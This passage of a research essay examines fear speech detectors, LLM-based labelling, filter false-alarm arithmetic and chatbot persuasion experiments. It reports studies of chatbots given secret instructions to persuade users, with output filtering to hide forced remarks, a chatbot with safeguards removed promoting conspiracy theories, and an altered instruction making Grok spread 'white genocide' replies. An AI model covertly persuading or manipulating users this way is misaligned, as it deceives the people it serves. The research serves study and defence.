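Differences in sampling explain little of this gap. The hand-coded sample represented each topic equally, while COVID-19, the topic with the most fear speech, made up over 40 per cent of the larger set. But weighting the hand-coded results by topic size raises the figure only to about 15 per cent.

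False alarms explain much more. If 15 per cent of the posts were fear speech and the detector made errors at the same rates as in its test, it would flag

$$0.82 \times 15\% + 0.24 \times 85\% \approx 33\%$$

of them, almost exactly what it did flag. On this reading, nearly two thirds of the flagged posts were false alarms. The gap was widest for COVID-19 protest channels writing about the pandemic, where human coders found about 14 per cent and the detector flagged 49 per cent.

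The 21 per cent for the full collection is harder to judge. The detector flagged only 3.4 per cent of all posts in the first half of 2018, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 24 per cent of all harmless posts. It must have made far fewer mistakes on posts about everyday subjects than on the crisis posts in its test.

This also complicates the finding that fear speech grew along with the number of posts, reaching 25.6 per cent in late 2021. Greipl and colleagues see the growth as a sign that fear speech can indicate radicalisation. They may be right, but the detector flagged pandemic posts especially often, so part of the rise could reflect more posts about the pandemic. Coding a few hundred posts by hand from each year would help to show whether it does.

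### Labelling with larger language models

A large language model can label text from written instructions, without thousands of training examples. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, tested how well GPT-4 could reproduce human labels on 27 tasks from 11 published studies, including labelling fear speech and hate speech on Gab. They gave it each study's definitions, improved the prompt using 250 labelled texts, and tested it on 1,000 others. They chose password-protected datasets so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

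The median F1 was 0.71, but on nine of the 27 tasks GPT-4 either missed more than half of the items it was meant to find or produced more false positives than true positives. It also did badly where the original annotators had agreed least, so fear speech on Gab was probably one of the harder tasks. GPT-4 is now several generations old and a current model would probably do better, but no model can closely match human labels that are inconsistent.

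Pangakis and Wolken suggest that people review every text the model flags, because it usually had better recall than precision. This is practical for a researcher with 10,000 posts, but not for a chatbot that must answer within seconds.

For *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025), Gerard, Hanley and colleagues instead trained a smaller language model on the Gab labels. They ran it on posts about the 2024 American election from X and Truth Social, the network Donald Trump founded. Narratives that began on Truth Social contained 22.5 per cent more fear speech, in relative terms, than those that began on X.

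The model's macro F1 on Gab was about 0.62, so the team counted a post as fear speech only if it scored above 0.75. The difference between the platforms also held at a threshold of 0.9. A higher threshold removes many doubtful cases, but it doesn't help if Truth Social posts score higher merely because they sound more like Gab posts. Checking for that would require new human labels for posts from both platforms.

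Several models can also vote on each label. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), six language models sorted nearly 100,000 election posts from X into categories such as conspiracy, sensationalism and hate speech, but not fear speech. Their patterns of agreement were comparable to those of 34 crowdworkers, and the models were more consistent with one another than the people were. That consistency is limited evidence that the labels are correct, because models that learned from similar text can all make the same mistake.

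### Few datasets and many disagreements

Developers have little data for training or testing a fear speech detector. Shankaran and colleagues found 37 relevant datasets, but only three works that study fear speech itself: the WhatsApp, Gab and Telegram projects. The other datasets cover related subjects, such as appeals to fear in propaganda or news stories that present immigrants as a threat.

Many of the 37 datasets are not usable as they stand. Only 21 had a working link when the team checked, and only 13 came with annotation guidelines. Developers who merge two datasets need those guidelines to check whether both count an attack on a government as fear speech. People had labelled 33 of the datasets by hand, but only 22 of those came with a measure of annotator agreement. Twenty-three of the datasets are in English. The three fear-speech projects all used social media posts, so anyone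 who wants to test a detector on chatbot answers will have to collect and label the answers first.

People who label new data will disagree as Saha's annotators did. When one annotator called a WhatsApp message fear speech, a second did so only about half the time. A detector that copied the first annotator perfectly would have a precision and recall of about 0.5 when tested against the second, and its developer could easily conclude that it was poor.

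Using the majority vote of several annotators removes careless mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether a true statement about a minority's birth rate is fear speech or demography. If five annotators split three to two, a different five might have reversed the result. The company has to decide such cases in its written policy, and it should report the detector's accuracy separately for texts on which the annotators were unanimous. A detector that fails on the unanimous texts is bad, but one that fails only on the contested texts may be about as good as a person.

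### A million answers

Even a good detector will mostly produce false alarms if fear speech is rare. No one has published the rate for any chatbot, so **the following figures are assumed**. Out of a million answers, 1,000 contain fear speech. The detector finds 70 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If $p$ is the share of answers with fear speech, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

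$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)} = \frac{700}{700 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.4\%$$

The company would block 50,650 answers to stop 700 that contain fear speech, and it would miss another 300. The next table uses different error rates for the same million answers.

| Recall and false-alarm rate | Fear speech blocked | Harmless answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 5% | 700 | 49,950 | 1.4% |
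| 82% and 24%, as in the Telegram test | 820 | 239,760 | 0.3% |
| 70% and 0.07% | 700 | About 700 | 50% |

To be right half the time, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless answer in 1,400.

A chatbot might get closer to this than the Telegram figures suggest, since most people ask about recipes, spreadsheets, homework and similar subjects, which a decent detector would hardly ever flag. Suppose only 20,000 of the million answers discuss an ethnic or religious group, and these include all 1,000 cases of fear speech. If the detector flags 24 per cent of the harmless answers about such groups and nothing else that is harmless, it produces 4,560 false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate is then below half a per cent, but the detector still blocks about one in four answers to ordinary questions about Muslims, Jews or the Roma.

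A second check can raise precision a great deal. Suppose a slower guard model rereads the 50,650 flagged answers in the first example, confirms 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the others. The company then blocks 630 cases of fear speech and 999 harmless answers, for a precision of 39 per cent. This is probably optimistic, because the two models are likely to misclassify the same harmless answers.

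### Harmless answers that look like fear speech

The harmless answers most at risk are the ones that describe a real threat. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Crime report | Police say a Varrin gang has robbed nine farms since March and is moving north. |
| History | When the Varrin army took the town in 1641, it killed a third of the families. |
| Asylum statement | The militia has burned four Varrin villages, and ours is the next on the road. |
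| Health warning | Measles has reached the next town. Unvaccinated children could die, so book an appointment this week. |
| A minority's warning | The National Party is making lists of Varrin homes. We should leave before the election. |

Classifiers have difficulty distinguishing crime reporting from fear speech because fear speech often consists of crime stories. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) describes a classifier for German political tweets that typically gave its highest hate scores to posts about crimes that refugees had supposedly committed. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgement, so the pattern was a real feature of the hateful tweets. But a classifier that learns to associate refugees and murder with hate may also flag a court report about an actual murder.

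A fear speech classifier could also block answers about history. The temple demolition that Saha's guidelines used as an example of fear speech is a proper subject for a history lesson. One frightening part was enough for the label, so the classifier could block a long, careful answer about religious conflict because of one paragraph explaining what a nationalist party claims.

Health warnings risk being blocked only under the wider definitions, which allow any entity to be the threat. Shankaran and colleagues summarise research showing that a strong appeal to fear changes behaviour best when it also offers a clear solution, and can backfire if it leaves people feeling helpless. Greipl's category of efficacious fear speech comes from the same theory. Health warnings therefore resemble fear speech more than they may seem to, because the call to action that makes a Telegram post more worrying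 also makes a measles warning effective.

The asylum statement and the minority's warning are the worst ones to block. Each blames a group for a grave wrong and says that more violence is coming, and the warning also urges people to act quickly, so both fit the form of fear speech almost perfectly. People under threat have the most reason to write such things, and a strict filter could refuse to help a refugee describe the persecution that made her flee. Toxicity filters have already made a similar mistake by treating harmless African-American English as rude.

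### What the text leaves out

Suppose state radio announces that the Varrin are coming to burn the farms, and a Varrin shopkeeper tells her neighbours that the militia is coming to burn their homes. Without the names, the two texts are nearly the same, but they are easy to tell apart using Buyse's questions about the speaker, the audience and the setting. The station reaches a whole country that may hear nothing else, while the shopkeeper is warning a few families. It also matters a great deal which group has been burning farms or homes.

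Buyse discusses the case of Jersild, a television journalist whom Denmark convicted over a programme in which racist young people explained their views. The words were not in dispute, but in 1994 the European Court of Human Rights found the conviction disproportionate, partly because he was a journalist and had no racist aim. A detector that read only the transcript would have correctly identified the words as racist and flagged the programme. The case was easier than many that Buyse has in mind, because no violence had followed.

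Buyse also argues that whoever restricts expression should in principle have to prove that the risk factors are present. He was writing about states, and blocking one answer is much milder than convicting a journalist. But a company that accepted this principle could not use the detector in the first example, because the company would have good grounds for only 700 of the detector's 50,650 blocks.

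A chatbot company's systems could find out about recent violence in a town through a web search, but they usually can't verify who the user is. Knowing more about the speaker may also create new errors. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines whether signs of a speaker's ethnicity affect whether language models classify the same text as hate speech. A filter that trusted the shopkeeper because she is Varrin would need to avoid distrusting other people because of the group they belong to.

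### Alternatives to blocking

A chatbot can often reduce the harm by giving a better answer. If a user asks whether the Varrin are driving other families out, and land records show that they aren't, the chatbot can say so. Chatbots regularly corrected the two threat narratives in FitzGerald's audit, but the audit didn't measure whether such corrections change anyone's mind.

In communication experiments that Buyse cites, people who encountered competing accounts of an issue relied less on the accounts and more on their own beliefs. A correction may therefore protect an undecided reader well but do little for someone who already fears the Varrin.

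Some frightening claims are true, so a chatbot can't correct them, but it can add context. If the Varrin really did become more than a quarter of the town's population last spring, the chatbot can add, for instance, that house prices rose just as fast in towns with no Varrin. The context has to be evidence. If the chatbot only adds that opinions differ, it repeats the false balance found in Kryshtal's audit.

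A company could also answer individual questions freely but refuse to help with mass persuasion. Someone who asks for forty messages about the Varrin, each in the voice of a different worried resident, reveals an aim that no single message would show. On WhatsApp, a tenth of the people who posted fear speech posted about 90 per cent of it, so stopping a few people could matter a lot.

The study of X and Truth Social suggests a limit to rules that look for bulk requests. Gerard and colleagues found that 0.33 per cent of users were the first to carry 68 per cent of the narratives, fearful or not, that crossed between the two sites. These users posted only slightly more than average, and their influence seemed to come from their position between communities. Such a user needs only one good message, so a rule that looks for bulk requests would miss them. It could also catch a health department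 that wants forty versions of a measles leaflet.

The remaining option is to train the chatbot itself not to write fear speech. The large differences between models in Kryshtal's audit suggest that this can work, although the audit measured a wider set of faults. A filter can only pass or block an answer, but a chatbot can also ask what a leaflet is for, leave out an invented statistic, or help a refugee describe an attack without claiming that every member of the other group took part.

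Training can fail when somebody changes the model's instructions, as happened at xAI in May 2025, so a separate check is still useful even if it blocks nothing. Suppose 20,000 previously harmless answers in the earlier million began to warn about the Varrin. The detector with a precision of 1.4 per cent would now flag about 63,650 answers instead of 50,650. An engineer who saw the daily count rise by a quarter could read a few dozen of the new flags and find the faulty instruction the same day.

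## How far the WhatsApp finding carries over to a chatbot

A toxicity classifier would give one of the Indian fear-speech messages the same low score if a chatbot had written it.

The harm carries over less easily. A frightening message in a political group reaches people who never asked for it, sometimes from someone they know, and some of them pass it on. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person who asked a question, so the same words could do very different amounts of harm in the two settings.

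### Groups and chatbots compared

| | WhatsApp political group | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | A member, often an activist or party supporter | A company's model, under the company's instructions |
| Who hears | Dozens of people at once | Usually one person |
| Did anyone ask for it? | Rarely | Usually |
| How it spreads | Members forward it to other groups | The model gives many people similar answers, or a user copies one |
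| Who can inspect it | Members and anyone with the group's link, but not WhatsApp | The user and usually the provider, but not outsiders |
| Who can correct it | Other members, administrators and fact-checkers | The provider, mainly for future answers |

The groups in which Saha and colleagues found fear speech had about 70 members on average, and each distinct message appeared about 6.9 times. An average message could therefore have reached roughly 480 people in the monitored groups alone, or somewhat fewer if some people belonged to several groups. A chatbot would have to give 480 people much the same answer to match that. This seldom happens by chance, but one faulty instruction can cause it within hours, as Grok's "white genocide" replies showed.

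Group messages are more persuasive when they come from someone the reader knows. Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025) explains that Indian children learn to defer to their elders, so they don't question what an uncle forwards. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) found that groups for relatives, friends or a local area were the most common kind in India, Indonesia and Colombia, the three countries it covered.

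However, Saha's team studied public political groups, where many members were probably strangers. A trusted relative such as an uncle matters more in family groups, which the team couldn't see. Political messages do get into such groups. In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella analysed messages from 4,818 groups, donated in 2024 by 3,127 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. About 10 per cent of the groups were explicitly political, but politics was the main topic of 16 per cent of the content.

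A chatbot is nobody's uncle, though people may come to trust one they use every day.

### Who can read the messages and correct them

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which means the company can't filter them on its servers. Saha and colleagues suggest putting a classifier on each user's phone instead, but note that it would have to become more accurate and small enough to fit. For now, moderation falls to group administrators, and 8 per cent of the people who posted fear speech administered groups where they posted it.

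A chatbot's provider can usually check an answer before delivering it, and can retrain the model if the answers are bad. But the provider decides what to check for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experimental chatbot with a secret instruction to argue about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Its output filter made the persuasion harder to notice. Another model judged whether each remark on the subject fitted the conversation naturally, and if a closing paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted it before the participant saw it.

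The provider's advantage also disappears when people run a model on their own computers, because the company that released it can't see their conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) added software to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, that chose its most persuasive reply at each turn. The model's effect on people's opinions rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

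Outside researchers could join the Indian WhatsApp groups because they were open to anyone with a link. These groups carried only a small fraction of WhatsApp's conversations, but Saha's team cites surveys in which one in six Indian users belonged to such a group. Researchers have no such link to somebody else's chatbot conversation, so they depend on the provider or on people who donate their transcripts, as 18 people did for the study of delusions.

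Researchers can at least question a chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so regular audits could catch a change. Such audits should work well for an instruction that affects every user, but less well if the answers depend on a user's location or earlier conversations, because a researcher's new account has neither the right location nor the history.

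Corrections often fail on WhatsApp. Garimella told the news site Context that 40 per cent of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times. Saha's team found a few messages that answered fear speech with something positive, but they were rare. A private chat with a chatbot seems worse than a WhatsApp group because nobody else is there to object, although a group of like-minded activists may not object much more.

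A chatbot provider that keeps records of conversations could identify everyone who received a faulty answer and send them a correction, which WhatsApp can't do. Retraining the model protects only the people who ask later.

### How much can a chatbot change people's minds?

Several large experiments have measured this since 2025, though they tested political opinions and conspiracy theories rather than fear of a minority.

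Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary chatbot use, some participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic was relevant. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and compared them with people who had no such conversation.

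In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a chatbot to argue for or against it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

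| What the chatbot did | People analysed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly for eight weeks | 2,566 | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Argued openly in one conversation | 1,406 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Argued about British politics in one conversation | 76,977 | 9.4 percentage points |
| Promoted a conspiracy theory | 1,092, shared with the next row | Belief up 13.6 points out of 100 |
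| Argued against a conspiracy theory | As above | Belief down 12.1 points |
| Debunked theories about the Trump shooting | 472 | Belief down 7.0 points |
| Debunked theories about Kirk's killing | 1,042 | Belief down 7.5 points |

In Velez's study, the covert campaign shifted people's answers by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.49 points. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have moved the vote by about 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have moved it by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

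The covert campaign had few chances to raise its subject. Velez's team chose a subject with many natural openings and added features to encourage talk about the economy, but 40 per cent of participants still never saw basic income mentioned, and it came up in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. Immigration, a common subject of fear speech, accounted for 0.3 per cent, so a chatbot secretly instructed to frighten people about migrants would have about three natural openings in every thousand conversations. If it forced the subject into others, as Grok did with photographs of dogs, people would notice. Even Velez's restrained chatbot struck participants as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to keep using it.

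The rarity of persuasive remarks doesn't fully explain the small effect. The team used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. Those people received more than twice as many persuasive remarks as the people with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further. A passing comment about basic income in a conversation about rent may not be very persuasive.

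Timing also exaggerates the contrast between the open and covert effects. Velez's team measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

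These results are reassuring about secret campaigns but less so about users who raise the subject themselves, such as someone who asks a chatbot whether the Varrin are taking over the town. If the chatbot replies with a long series of alarming claims, the open conversation is the better guide to what might happen. Participants in the experiments were paid to talk, but a worried tenant might do so without being paid.

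Calm, detailed argument was also the most persuasive kind in the British experiments. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. The chatbot also tended to persuade more in conditions where it made more checkable claims. The fear-speech message that Saha's team quotes uses dates and place names in much the same way. Hackenburg's results suggest why a polite, argumentative text could be effective, although opinions on British policy are very different from fear of one's neighbours.

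### Conversation, tailoring and forwarded messages

Unlike a forwarded message, a chatbot can answer the reader's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a 200-word message written by a model. For GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by about 7 percentage points and the conversation by about 10. Conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, which also gave the model time to present more information. The message had no known sender, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a message forwarded by a relative.

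In the study by Hackenburg's team, tailoring added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average. The model was given information about a participant's opinions and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. A commercial chatbot may have far more information about someone after a year of daily use, including what frightens them. The study didn't test that, but its result is a good reason not to assume that tailored fear speech would be several times as powerful as the ordinary kind.

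Changing people's opinions is also easier than changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour in experiments that involved petitions. But signing a petition takes a minute and harms nobody, so these results are weak evidence about whether a frightened reader would join an attack.

### The same tool can spread a belief or reduce it

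In the conspiracy experiment, promotion and debunking worked about equally well on average. The difference between 13.6 and 12.1 points was not statistically significant. The test used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the standard version gave similar results and tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. Participants also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more cooperative, possibly because they had chosen theories they already found partly believable.

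Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the share of plainly false claims in the promoting conversations from about 23 to 6 per cent, and the average increase in belief from 11.9 to 4.6 points. A rule against false statements would similarly reduce the problem of fear speech but not remove it, because a writer can still frighten people with true crimes and real population figures by leaving everything else out.

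A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

Correcting the false claims also worked. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and had the chatbot rebut its own claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came minutes later and participants couldn't easily avoid it, whereas someone who reads a false answer at home may never see a correction.

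Fear speech is most dangerous just after a violent event, when few facts are available, and the experiments after the two shootings are closer to those conditions. Debunking conversations reduced belief by 5.6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did after the Trump shooting, and by 6.5 points more after Kirk's death. The chatbot had little evidence to cite in the Trump case, so it relied more on asking questions and pointing out how much was still unknown.

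The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump shooting, participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to expect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a new attack on a church. Debunking also didn't change support for political violence in the Kirk experiment, though that support was already very low and had little room to fall.

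Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. A chatbot can therefore help a frightened user, and it is hard to say the same of a political WhatsApp group.

### AI-generated material in Indian groups

A user can copy a chatbot's text into a WhatsApp group, where it has a human sender and others may forward it. Early evidence suggests this was rare. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* examined data donated by about 400 people in rural Uttar Pradesh, including just over 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen of these items, or under 0.6 per cent, were recognisably AI-generated, and nearly all of those were images or videos.

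He found no AI-generated text, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Readers often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a paragraph. The sample also contained only items that had spread widely, so it would have missed a campaign that sent each group its own version of a message. And models wrote much worse Hindi in 2023 than they do now.

A few of the AI videos did resemble fear speech. In one, a muscular Hindu monk attacked Muslims and recounted injustices by Muslim rulers centuries ago. In another, a woman complained that Muslims received special treatment. Saha's annotators would have recognised the historical grievances, but a text classifier would need a transcript to score either video.

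The only recent figures come from fact-checkers. In *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, Chowdhury (2026) counted how many of the items debunked by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM were AI-generated.

| Year | AI-related fact-checks | Share of all BOOM's fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 97 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 108 | 8.35% |
| 2025 | 219 | 20.5% |

The number doubled in 2025, and the share rose even faster because BOOM published fewer fact-checks, 1,067 compared with about 1,290 the year before. Muslims were the main target of the false claims for the fifth year running, with 97 fact-checks, although Chowdhury doesn't say how many of those involved AI. One AI-generated video showed a young man pleading for his life, and people shared it as footage of a Hindu victim in Bangladesh.

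The 20.5 per cent figure shows that the 2023 count is out of date, but it is not an estimate of how much WhatsApp content is AI-generated, because fact-checkers choose striking and popular claims. A new count would need donated messages from 2026 and a way to identify machine-written text, which may be impossible for short messages.

Text may spread less effectively in WhatsApp groups than video. In the 2024 donations that Nemani and Garimella analysed, 10.3 per cent of political videos carried the "forwarded many times" label, compared with 1.1 per cent of political texts. For content about violence, the figures were 24.3 per cent for videos and 0.75 per cent for texts. A chatbot that writes a video script may therefore do more to spread fear than one whose answers people paste directly.

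*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that campaigners in India have also used AI to match videos to the caste and occupation of their audience. This may not make the videos much more persuasive, since tailoring added little in the British experiments.

Garimella argues that producing propaganda was never the hard part. The BJP already had people to write its messages and a large network of groups to distribute them. This seems right for an established party. AI could matter more to a new group that has members willing to forward messages but nobody who writes well.

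### Legal pressure and training pressure

Saha's team suggests that India's hate-speech laws may push people towards subtler wording. Training a model to get low toxicity scores also penalises crude language, so it might similarly push the model from insults towards politely worded harmful content.

The evidence for the legal half is mostly circumstantial. Saha and colleagues cite a newspaper report that administrators were liable for offensive posts, but say only that such laws "could be a reason" for users' caution. They didn't ask any users why they had chosen their words.

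Interviews with group administrators give mixed evidence on whether fear of the law makes people soften what they write on WhatsApp. In *One Style Does Not Regulate All* (2024), administrators of mainly Hindu groups in India described openly Islamophobic hate speech, so the law had not stopped it. One participant worried that the government of Bangladesh might trace messages and accuse administrators, but was talking about criticism of the government. The same participant added that "People think writing on WhatsApp is safe," a belief that would give them little reason to soften their language.

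Gab offers a rough comparison because it removed very little. Fear speech was common there, so people write it even without a legal threat. But the classifier Saha's team used on Gab labelled nearly twice as many posts hate speech as fear speech, whereas on WhatsApp the team struggled to find any hate speech. Pressure may have changed the mix of fear and hate speech, but the difference could also come from the platforms' different users, languages and politics. A stronger test would count both kinds of message in the same groups before and after a well-publicised prosecution.

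On training, Welbl's and Xu's teams found in their detoxification studies that penalising toxicity changes what a model writes, mostly through avoidance. Neither team counted frightening claims, so polite fear speech could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Hackenburg's experiments provide a looser analogy. The team trained a model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. With the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was a side effect of selection that didn't reward it. But when the team instead trained the models to imitate persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed. Such side effects are real, but their direction is hard to predict.

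A chatbot also differs from a human writer in motive. Somebody who wants to turn a town against the Varrin still wants to after reading about a prosecution, so they look for safer words. A model that has learned to avoid insults is not left with any such purpose. It will write polite fear speech only if something else causes it to, such as its training data, another part of its training or the user's request.

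The user's request is the most plausible of these. Suppose a man asks for a leaflet that calls the Varrin filthy. The chatbot declines to insult anyone and offers a respectful version, which warns that they will soon control the council and nobody will be able to stop them. The leaflet still serves the man's hostile purpose, but the chatbot's training has made it polite. This version is more likely than the one he asked for to get past a toxicity filter wherever he posts it, and perhaps more likely to persuade his neighbours.

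Researchers could test whether penalising toxicity pushes a model towards polite but harmful answers by training two copies of one model, only one of them with the penalty, and giving both the same requests for material about ethnic and religious groups. People who didn't know which copy had written each answer would label the answers for hate speech and fear speech. If the penalised copy produced less hate speech but the same amount of fear speech, the penalty would merely have failed to reduce fear speech. The idea would be supported only if that copy produced more fear speech than the other.
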